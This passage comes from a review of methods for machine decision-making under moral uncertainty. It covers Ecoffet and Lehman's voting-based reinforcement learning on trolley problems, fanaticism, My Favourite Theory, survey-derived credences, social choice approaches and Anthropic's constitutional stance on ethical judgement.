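Switching is the obvious compromise when X is large, because it is nearly as good as pushing by utilitarian standards and avoids the worst option by deontological standards. Nash voting almost never selected it, and the few exceptions were artefacts near the point where the choice flips. Instead, it selected the option ranked first by whichever theory had slightly more credence. This defeats much of the purpose of hedging, since Lockhart's case for expected rightness rested on compromises like this one.

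Ecoffet and Lehman traced the problem to tactical voting by hiding each sub-agent's opponent from it during training. The opponent might be utilitarianism, deontology or an artificial theory that swaps deontology's scores for pushing and switching. Because a sub-agent could not tailor its votes to a known opponent, it sometimes voted in a way that allowed the compromise to be chosen.

The Nash voting results are also tentative, because training often failed to stabilize. In those cases, Ecoffet and Lehman chose the snapshot they judged to best represent the equilibrium. When they repeated the large-man problem twice within an episode, they could not tell whether any stable equilibrium existed.

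### Variance voting over time

The alternative is to take tactics away and compute each theory's votes directly from its Q-values:

vote of theory *i* for action *a* in state *s* = (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s)) ÷ σ_i

Here μ_i(s) is the average of the theory's Q-values for the actions available in that state. The method computes σ_i by taking the variance of the theory's Q-values among the actions in each state, averaging it over all the states the agent meets, and taking the square root. The agent again picks the action with the highest credence-weighted total.

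With only one state, this method is MacAskill's variance normalization. If that state has two options, variance normalization ignores stakes, as Lockhart's Principle does. Ecoffet and Lehman made the method sensitive to stakes by averaging over states.

Suppose instead that the agent meets trolley problems with two people and with ten people equally often, and that its credence in utilitarianism is 0.45. Utilitarianism's σ is about 3.2 across the two cases, so its vote for switching is 0.16 when two people are at risk and 1.41 when ten are. Deontology's vote for doing nothing is 1 in both cases. After weighting by credence, deontology wins the first case by 0.55 to 0.07 and utilitarianism wins the second by 0.63 to 0.55. If the agent normalized each case separately, deontology would win both.

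Averaging also partly solves a problem that Bogosian left to the designer, the choice of a "general set" of actions, because the set here comes from the agent's own experience.

Variance voting also produces compromises. If the large-man problem is treated as a single state, with five people on the track and equal credences, switching scores 0.39 and the other two options score −0.20 each. Switching wins at any credence in utilitarianism between 0.25 and 0.75. It also wins under Lockhart's Principle at equal credences, by 0.75 to 0.5. In Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments, the trained agents switched when the two credences were fairly close, and they did so over a wider range of credences as X grew.

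The drawback is that the policy depends on σ, which in turn depends on which states the policy leads to. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case with two equally credible theories in which training can never settle. Following theory 2's preference leads to a state where theory 2 has more at stake than theory 1. This raises theory 2's σ and shrinks its votes, so theory 1 outvotes it the next time. Following theory 1's preference then leads to a state where theory 1 has more at stake, and the agent switches back for the same reason. A policy that chose between the two options at random, with equal probability, would be stable. Ecoffet and Lehman outline an algorithm that might find such a policy, but they did not test it.

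### Lying to the guard for nothing

The sequence of decisions also affects how the agent should learn its Q-values. In the third experiment, a guard protects the large man, and the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push the man.

| | Lie to the guard | Push the man | Do nothing (hits X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0 | −1 | −X |
| Deontology | −0.5 | −4 | 0 |

Doing nothing makes sense if deontology has enough credence, and lying and then pushing makes sense if utilitarianism does. Lying and then not pushing never makes sense, because the same people are hit as if the agent had done nothing, and the agent has also lied.

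Agents trained with Q-learning, a standard method, often did that. Q-learning values an action by assuming that the best possible action will follow it. When it is applied to each theory separately, it assumes the next action will be best by that theory's standards, even when another theory will determine that action. Researchers call this the illusion of control.

With five people on the track, for example, utilitarianism's Q-value for lying is −1, as if the push were certain to follow, and its Q-value for not lying is −5. Deontology's Q-value for lying is only −0.5, as if the agent were certain not to push. If the credences are equal and both decisions count equally in the average variance, utilitarianism's vote of 1 for lying beats deontology's vote of 0.18 against it. At the next step, deontology's vote of 1.40 against pushing beats utilitarianism's vote of 1 for it. The agent therefore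 lies but does not push, and the trolley hits five people.

Ecoffet and Lehman's remedy, Variance-SARSA, updates each theory's Q-values using the action the agent actually takes next. If deontology's vote will stop the agent from pushing, utilitarianism's Q-value for lying falls to −5, the same as for not lying, so deontology's preference against lying determines the choice. In their experiments the pointless lie disappeared, apart from rare cases, which they attributed to imperfect training. Nash voting also largely avoided it. Earlier work on single choices could not have revealed this problem, so finding it is perhaps the clearest gain from studying sequences of choices.

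### The option that nobody chooses

The fourth experiment goes back to the simple trolley problem and adds a "doomsday" action that harms a great many people.

| | Switch (hits 1) | Do nothing (hits X) | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Both theories rank doomsday last, and the agents never chose it. Yet in many cases, adding it changed the outcome of variance voting from switching to doing nothing.

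In one example decision, five people are on the track, and the agent has a credence of 0.8 in utilitarianism and 0.2 in deontology.

| | Switch | Do nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockhart's Principle, without doomsday | **0.8** | 0.2 | – |
| Lockhart's Principle, with doomsday | 0.980 | **0.989** | 0 |
| Variance normalization, without doomsday | **0.6** | −0.6 | – |
| Variance normalization, with doomsday | 0.696 | **0.717** | −1.413 |

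Under Lockhart's Principle, utilitarianism's scale now has to run from −1 to −300. The difference between one person harmed and five, which used to fill the whole scale, shrinks to 4/299, or about 0.013. Deontology's scale runs only to −10, so its objection to switching shrinks to 0.1. Even after weighting by credence, that objection is larger than the utilitarian case for switching, at 0.02 against about 0.011. In effect, most of utilitarianism's influence goes toward opposing an outcome that was never going to happen. The verdict under variance normalization reverses for the same reason.

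The reversal depends on the doomsday scores. If deontology also scored doomsday at −300, the agent would still switch under both rules. The extra option does not affect a weighted sum of the raw scores, but only because that method treats the theories' scales as already comparable.

One possible fix is to remove any option that every theory ranks below another option before measuring the variance. Ecoffet and Lehman reply that a third theory favouring doomsday would bring back both the option and the problem, even if it had only a tiny credence. They suggest measuring variance only over the actions the policy takes, but do not test this. The problem can also arise in ordinary driving. A car in traffic can nearly always swerve into a crowd, so a theory that condemns this much more strongly than its rivals do would have less influence over routine decisions.

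### Arrow's theorem and the choice of method

Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that no voting method can avoid every failure of this sort, because of a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Applied to moral theories, it shows that with three or more options, no voting system without an element of chance can meet three requirements at once. The agent should not choose B if every theory ranks A above B (Pareto efficiency). Adding a new option should not make the agent switch from A to B (independence of irrelevant alternatives). No single theory should settle every decision regardless of the others (non-dictatorship). Arrow's proof concerned voters who only rank the options, but the result also holds for numerical scores if one voter's scores can't be compared with another's, as is the case here.

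Variance voting satisfies the Pareto requirement, because an option that scores higher on every theory also has a higher weighted total. The doomsday case shows that it violates independence. The doomsday option did not affect Nash voting, and Ecoffet and Lehman speculate, without proof, that Nash voting satisfies independence and violates Pareto. They also worry that a sub-agent might learn to steer towards situations in which a rival theory has a lot at stake, so that the rival's sub-agent spends its budget. They did not investigate whether this happens.

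They decline to say which method is best because they think it depends on the theories and the setting, including how much harm uncooperative voting could do and how easily irrelevant options could affect the outcome. From their evidence, though, variance voting seems to be the better starting point. Nash voting ignored stakes and compromise in ordinary one-off dilemmas and was often unstable, whereas variance voting was only mildly unstable, and only in the guard problem.

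### Small worlds and later work

All of these experiments used small grids with a handful of possible outcomes. Ecoffet and Lehman wrote the theories' scores by hand, and the doomsday case shows how much can depend on those scores. They suggest that machine learning could help, for instance by training classifiers to recognize bodily harm or broken promises, and that an agent might one day revise its own credences. They also trained agents under many randomly chosen credences, so that a designer could change the credences later without retraining.

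They also point out that, whatever the voting method, an agent that explores too little may settle on a policy that is worse by every theory's standards than one it never found. For example, the trolley might have a hidden fail-safe button that would remove the dilemma. But Szabo and Modgil warn that learning by trial and error can be disastrous where the errors have moral consequences. Ecoffet and Lehman propose training in simulation, which avoids harming anybody, provided that the simulation is accurate enough.

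In 2021 Ecoffet and Lehman called for tests of their algorithms at scale, but nobody appears to have run them. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, also deal with sequences of decisions, but they replace credences with a ranking of theories, and their agent plans from known probabilities instead of learning. It looks for actions that it would have the least reason to regret, whatever the outcome. They test it on a case with six states and two time steps, in which a diabetic has lost his insulin and could steal his neighbour's.

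Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, remove the need for handwritten scores by prompting a language model to judge the available actions from five moral outlooks. The combined judgements become part of the agent's reward. The two test worlds are still small. In one, a robot crosses an eight-by-eight grid to fetch milk, and should comfort crying babies on the way without waking sleeping ones. In the other, a car on a five-lane road avoids collisions and picks up stranded grandmothers. The method also departs from proportional say, because its rule for combining judgements gives less weight to an outlook that conflicts with the others, so a dissenting theory would lose influence whatever its credence.

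Reinforcement learning on moral questions has now been applied to language models, but without the voting between theories. *MoralReason* (2025) describes training models to apply utilitarian, deontological or virtue ethics consistently across 680 ambiguous scenarios. The training is meant to make a model follow a given framework in new situations, rather than find a compromise between several.

The larger-scale method most similar to variance voting is *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), though it doesn't involve moral theories. It trains language models on several rewards at once, such as one for a correct answer and one for the right format. It divides each reward by its own standard deviation and then adds the results, with weights if some goals matter more. It normalizes within each group of answers to the same question, not across questions. With two answers per group, a reward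 difference of any size therefore becomes the same size, as in the single-state trolley problem.

When one goal was much easier than another, the model often concentrated on the easy one whatever weights Liu and colleagues assigned. Withholding the reward for the easy goal until the model had done well enough on the hard one worked better. The same problem could arise when credences are used as weights to give moral theories proportional say, since theories may also differ in how hard they are to learn. A rule against lying is probably easier to learn than how to do the most good over the long run, so a theory's credence could be a poor guide to its influence on a trained model.

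## Objections to hedging and the alternatives

Harman and Weatherson deny that moral credences should guide action at all. Most critics who write about machines accept that a designer has to do something about moral disagreement, but they dispute how much an unlikely theory should count and who decides.

### When an improbable theory takes over

The firefighting robot described earlier chooses a room because of a theory with a credence of 0.01. In the full version of the case, Szabo and colleagues give the robot about five minutes before human firefighters arrive. A person has collapsed in the room on the right and will die unless the robot controls the flames. Four people live behind the closed door on the left, with a 50% chance that they are at home, so the expected number of people saved there is two. Utilitarianism therefore slightly favours the left room. The deontological theory treats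 rescuing someone in immediate danger as close to an absolute duty, and the robot chooses the right room because this theory gives the left one a score of −10,000.

The result would be the same at a far lower credence in deontology. Deontology's scores for the two rooms differ by 9,000 and utilitarianism's by 1, so deontology determines the choice at any credence above 1 in 9,001.

Szabo and colleagues were the first to define fanaticism formally. They call a method k-fanatical if, for any set of theories and any set of actions, it is possible to add theories with a total credence of k or less that settle the ranking of the actions, whatever the original theories imply. They prove that maximizing expected choiceworthiness is k-fanatical for every k, however small. They call this "Pascalian", after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies belief in God.

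The proof depends on the gaps between scores. A new theory with credence k determines the ranking of actions if the smallest gap between its scores for any two actions is more than (1 − k)/k times the largest gap in the old theories' combined scores. With a credence of 0.01, the new theory's smallest gap must be more than 99 times as large, and a theory can have gaps of that size.

They propose two replacements, the trimmed mean and the highest median. For each action, the trimmed mean discards the theories that give the lowest scores, up to a total credence of k, and those that give the highest, up to the same total. It then takes the weighted sum of the remaining scores. This resists takeover by theories with a combined credence of k or less, but not by theories with more. The highest median picks the action with the highest median score, weighting each theory by its credence. No group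 of theories with less than half the total credence can systematically take it over.

| Credence in deontology | Expected choiceworthiness | Trimmed mean (k = 0.1) | Highest median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Right | Left | Left |
| 0.2 | Right | Right | Left |
| 0.6 | Right | Right | Right |

The median has a serious drawback: once any theory has more than half the credence, the others have no effect, even if one of them has a credence of 0.49 and the chosen action counts as a massacre under it. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge this and lean towards trimming with a moderate k, though they don't say what k should be.

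Defenders of expected choiceworthiness have a good reply if the theories' scores already lie on one scale, as Szabo and colleagues assume. In that case, −10,000 is thousands of times worse than utilitarianism's −2, and a 1% chance of doing something that bad seems worth avoiding, just as a 1% chance of an explosion would be. The reply is weaker if the 0.01 is not a probability. Szabo and colleagues define credence as the extent to which a society supports a theory, and they object that a theory with hardly any support would override one that nearly everybody holds. So whether the robot is fanatical or prudent depends partly on what a credence measures, which the journal editors had already found unclear in Bogosian's procedure. The proof is troubling on either reading because it sets no minimum for k, so a theory with a one-in-a-billion chance of being true could still determine what the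 robot does if its scores were large enough.

Because the result assumes a common scale, it also does not carry over directly to Bogosian's normalized procedure. His machine combines comparable theories by a weighted sum, so if deontology and utilitarianism are comparable, it too chooses the right-hand room. If they are not, the machine divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, and it chooses the left-hand room when these two rooms are the only options.

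Normalizing over a wider general set permits a milder kind of takeover. Suppose a theory treats one action in 10,000 as terrible and the rest as equal. The terrible action then lies 100 standard deviations below the others, so a credence of 0.01 in this theory is enough to outweigh a difference of one standard deviation on a rival theory with credence 0.99. But the first theory has no influence on choices among the other 9,999 actions.

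### Following the most credible theory

When one theory has more than half the credence, taking the median amounts to following that theory. Some philosophers have argued for following the most likely theory in every case, which Lockhart named My Favourite Theory. This approach appeals to designers because it doesn't require putting rival theories on a common scale.

Gustafsson and Torpman (2014), in *In defence of my favourite theory*, add that following one's favourite theory keeps a person's choices consistent over time. Doing whatever is most probably right, which is close to Lockhart's first rule, can make them inconsistent. Suppose three equally credible theories rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three rank B above C, two rank A above B, and two rank C above A. Someone who starts with C would pay a little to swap it for B, then for A, and then for C again, ending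 up with the option she started with and less money. A person who follows one theory with a consistent ranking never does this.

The standard objection to My Favourite Theory is that it ignores unequal stakes. Suppose a person has credence 0.6 in T1 and 0.4 in T2. Going up is worth 5 on T1 and 1 on T2, while going down is worth 4 on both. Under My Favourite Theory she should go up. Compared with going down, she then gains 1 if T1 is true and loses 3 if T2 is true. The expected value is 3.4 for going up and 4 for going down.

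Defenders answer that the objection assumes an exchange rate between the theories, without which nobody can say that T2 has more at stake. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, gives the example of total and average utilitarianism. If one unit of average well-being counts the same as one unit of total well-being, average utilitarianism has almost no influence on most choices, and any other rate seems arbitrary.

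But Gustafsson now rejects My Favourite Theory because of a case that needs no exchange rate between theories. A person begins with credence 0.5 in each of two theories. She knows that a new paper contains a strong argument for one of them and that reading it will raise her credence in that theory to 0.6, but she doesn't know which theory it is. After reading the paper, she will face one of two choices, depending on which theory it supports.

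| | Up, if the paper supports T1 | Up, if the paper supports T2 | Down, in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value on T1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Value on T2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Under My Favourite Theory, she should go up in both cases. If T1 is true, the paper has a 0.6 chance of supporting it, so her plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while going down in both cases is worth 4. The figures for T2 are the same. She therefore knows before she reads the paper that her plan has a lower expected value than going down in both cases, whichever theory is true.

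This objection is more damaging than the first, but it also counts against several forms of hedging. She should go up in both cases according to Lockhart's Principle of Equity, the Borda count and variance normalization over the available options. Gustafsson argues that, without a way to compare stakes, the only difference between the two options is which theory has slightly more credence.

Ecoffet and Lehman's variance voting does better here because it averages the variance over both situations. If the paper supports T1, T2's weighted vote against going up is 0.54 and T1's vote for it is 0.27, so the agent goes down. Gustafsson rejects fixes of this kind because they make a choice depend on options the person can no longer reach. Deliberating that way would be odd for a person, but it seems less odd for a machine whose designers settle its policy before it acts.

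My Favourite Theory also requires somebody to decide what counts as one theory. In the survey of philosophers that Takeshita and colleagues used, virtue ethics leads with 37%, but if a designer splits it into two equal versions, each has only 18.5% and a rival family wins with 32%. Gustafsson would treat two versions as one theory only if the agent is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. A designer could rarely be certain of that, so each broad family would break up into many small theories, and the winner might have very little credence.

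### Whose credences

If credences represent people's views, someone has to measure them. Martinho and colleagues used a 2017 survey in which 99 Dutch car commuters each supported or opposed 16 proposed transport schemes. Each scheme would raise or lower car tax by €300 a year, travel time by 20 minutes per working day, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by five a year.

The researchers then fitted a latent class model, which sorts people by their choices without predefined groups. The model estimates each group's size and the weight its members give to each consequence. The researchers used the group sizes as credences and the weights as moral theories.

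Martinho and colleagues settled on three groups. About 14% of people cared only about lower tax, about 22% cared most about travel time, and the remaining 65% or so wanted improvements in everything, especially fewer serious injuries. Their statistical criterion favoured at least four groups, but they thought that was too many to interpret.

The researchers compared two imaginary AI systems that choose policies for this population. The "morally uncertain" system adds up the three groups' scores, weighted by group size, and the "morally certain" one uses a single set of weights fitted to everybody. The two systems ranked the 16 original schemes identically. When the researchers generated 5,000 random pairs of policies, the systems chose differently in 85 of them, or 1.7%. In one of those 85 pairs, the certain system chose a policy that saved time but was less safe, and the uncertain system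 chose a safer, more expensive one.

Martinho and colleagues take the 85 cases as a sign that moral uncertainty matters, but their experiment could hardly have shown a large difference. Each group's score is a weighted sum of the same four consequences, and an average of weighted sums is also a weighted sum. The "uncertain" system therefore behaves exactly like a system without uncertainty that has slightly different weights. It cannot represent an absolute prohibition, for example, although Martinho and colleagues suggest that later versions could include taboos.

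Comparability is a problem here too. The model assumes that everyone's choices contain the same amount of random noise, so a group whose members choose more consistently gets larger weights and so more influence than its size alone would give it.

Szabo and Modgil worry instead that surveys ask about simplified situations and leave out circumstances that should affect how much a theory counts. They propose giving each theory a reliability rating between 0 and 1 for each action. The machine multiplies the theory's credence by this rating and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the burning hospital example, utilitarianism starts with credence 0.6 and deontology with 0.4. Because the forecast about the blockade was hurried, utilitarianism gets a rating of only 0.1 for the insulin room, which lowers its credence there to about 0.13.

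An action can then lose to one that every theory ranks lower, which violates the weak Pareto principle. Szabo and Modgil illustrate this with act utilitarianism, which judges each act by calculating its consequences, and two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where it has them and calculates consequences where it does not. Both theories' judgements of the insulin room depend on the doubtful forecast. For the patient's room, two-level utilitarianism can rely on a rule about saving lives, so only its judgement of that room gets a rating of 1.

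| | Insulin room: score | Insulin room: credence | Patient's room: score | Patient's room: credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted total | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

The robot goes to the patient, although the insulin room scores higher under both theories. Szabo and Modgil prove that the same can happen under a broad class of methods if context can change the credences freely.

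Their comparison with Simpson's paradox explains the arithmetic better than it justifies the choice. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had higher admission rates than men in most of the largest departments but a lower rate overall, because a larger share of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Those overall figures only described past admissions, whereas the robot has to act on its totals and would do something that none of the theories it represents recommends. That is a serious fault in a method meant to respect a range of moral views.

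They also suggest asking the user for context. In their example, an assistant helps Sally choose between holidays in Malaga and Lanzarote. Sally prefers Malaga for its lower carbon footprint, and the assistant reminds her that she used to put value for money in hotels first. She answers that she will hardly be in the hotel, so sustainability matters more this time. Her answer is more convincing than a reliability rating because she gives her own reason for the change, but this approach only works when there is time to ask.

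### Social choice as a substitute for moral theory

Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. In a 2024 position paper, Conitzer and colleagues argued that it should guide AI alignment when human feedback conflicts. Much of the case for this is practical. People have not agreed on a moral theory, and developers who train models on feedback from people who disagree are already combining preferences, often without deliberately choosing a method.

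Social choice theory can at least show how a method will behave. Conitzer and colleagues emphasize independence of clones, meaning near-copies of an option should not change the result, and strategy-proofness, meaning nobody should gain by misreporting their preferences. The Borda count violates independence of clones when the option of telling a patient's family is split into telling them by phone and telling them by letter. Tactical voting caused much of the trouble with Nash voting.

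Baum and Slavkovik (2025) agree in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that some aggregation is unavoidable but deny that it can replace moral reasoning. Someone still has to decide who gets a say, how to measure their preferences and which procedure to use. These are moral decisions, and Baum and Slavkovik worry that developers will hide them inside a trained model or a vague procedure.

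In one of their examples, the choice of procedure changes which options are permissible. A moderation system must decide whether to remove "Napalm Girl", a historic war photograph that shows a naked child. Removing it does well on protecting children but badly on preserving history. Keeping it does well on preserving history and on public access but badly on protecting children. If the system requires at least two points in an option's favour, only keeping the photograph is permissible. If any point against an option rules it out, neither option is permissible.

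Conitzer and colleagues also value anonymity, the principle that a person's identity should not affect the outcome. Baum and Slavkovik reply that some decisions belong to particular people. Someone who thinks nudity is wrong may want her own phone to block nude images, whatever the majority thinks.

The Dutch survey supports Baum and Slavkovik's argument. The policies it covered would change the number of road deaths, but its respondents were all people who commute by car. Anyone who always walks or cycles had no say, and no method of combining the answers could correct that.

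However, their argument applies equally to the alternatives. A designer who picks one theory, or sets credences in several, has also decided whose judgement counts. So the argument gives no reason to prefer moral theory to social choice. It does mean developers should not present either approach as neutral, and should state their assumptions so that others can challenge them.

### Planning without a common score

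Kolker and colleagues avoid adding up the theories' scores. The people responsible for a system approve its theories and may rank them, with ties allowed. The planner then checks every possible outcome of each plan for objections. An outcome is open to objection if, by some theory's standards, another plan could have led to something better and already had better prospects when the agent chose. A higher-ranked theory that favours the original plan can cancel the objection. The planner picks the plan with the lowest regret score, which weights the number of objections to each outcome by that outcome's probability.

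In one set of experiments, Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin, must survive 200 minutes until his next delivery. He can wait or try to take insulin from his neighbour Carla, who may die without it. When his welfare and hers rank equally, the planner selects stealing, with a regret score of 0.109. Adding an equally ranked rule against stealing raises the score to 0.237 but doesn't change the plan. If Carla's welfare ranks first, the planner selects staying at home.

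This method can include an absolute rule without an invented number for it, and enormous scores under one theory cannot dominate the decision. But a complaint counts the same whether it concerns a trivial loss or a death, so the method loses much of the sensitivity to stakes that motivated expected rightness. Because the method counts complaints theory by theory, adding a near-copy of a theory at the same rank also gives that view extra weight. The computation grows so quickly that Kolker and colleagues recommend the planner only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

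### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, treats moral uncertainty as a matter for judgement. Anthropic says it wants Claude to show skill and sensitivity in real decisions, "including in the context of moral uncertainty and disagreement". According to Lawfare, Anthropic chose good judgement applied in context over clear rules and decision procedures in the constitution.

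The constitution also mentions uncertainty between theories. In *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an ‘Ongoing Inquiry’*, rickmossart quotes a passage that advises Claude against adopting "a fixed ethical framework" and says it is possible to aim for "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions". (Metaethical positions are views about what morality itself is.) rickmossart would have liked firmer guidance.

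Anthropic asks Claude to use judgement rather than calculate an answer from credences, although calibrated uncertainty sounds much like a set of credences. Claude therefore doesn't need a common scale for rival theories. But Ecoffet and Lehman could change an agent's credence in utilitarianism from 0.4 to 0.6 and see what it did differently, and there is no such number to change when an agent relies on judgement.
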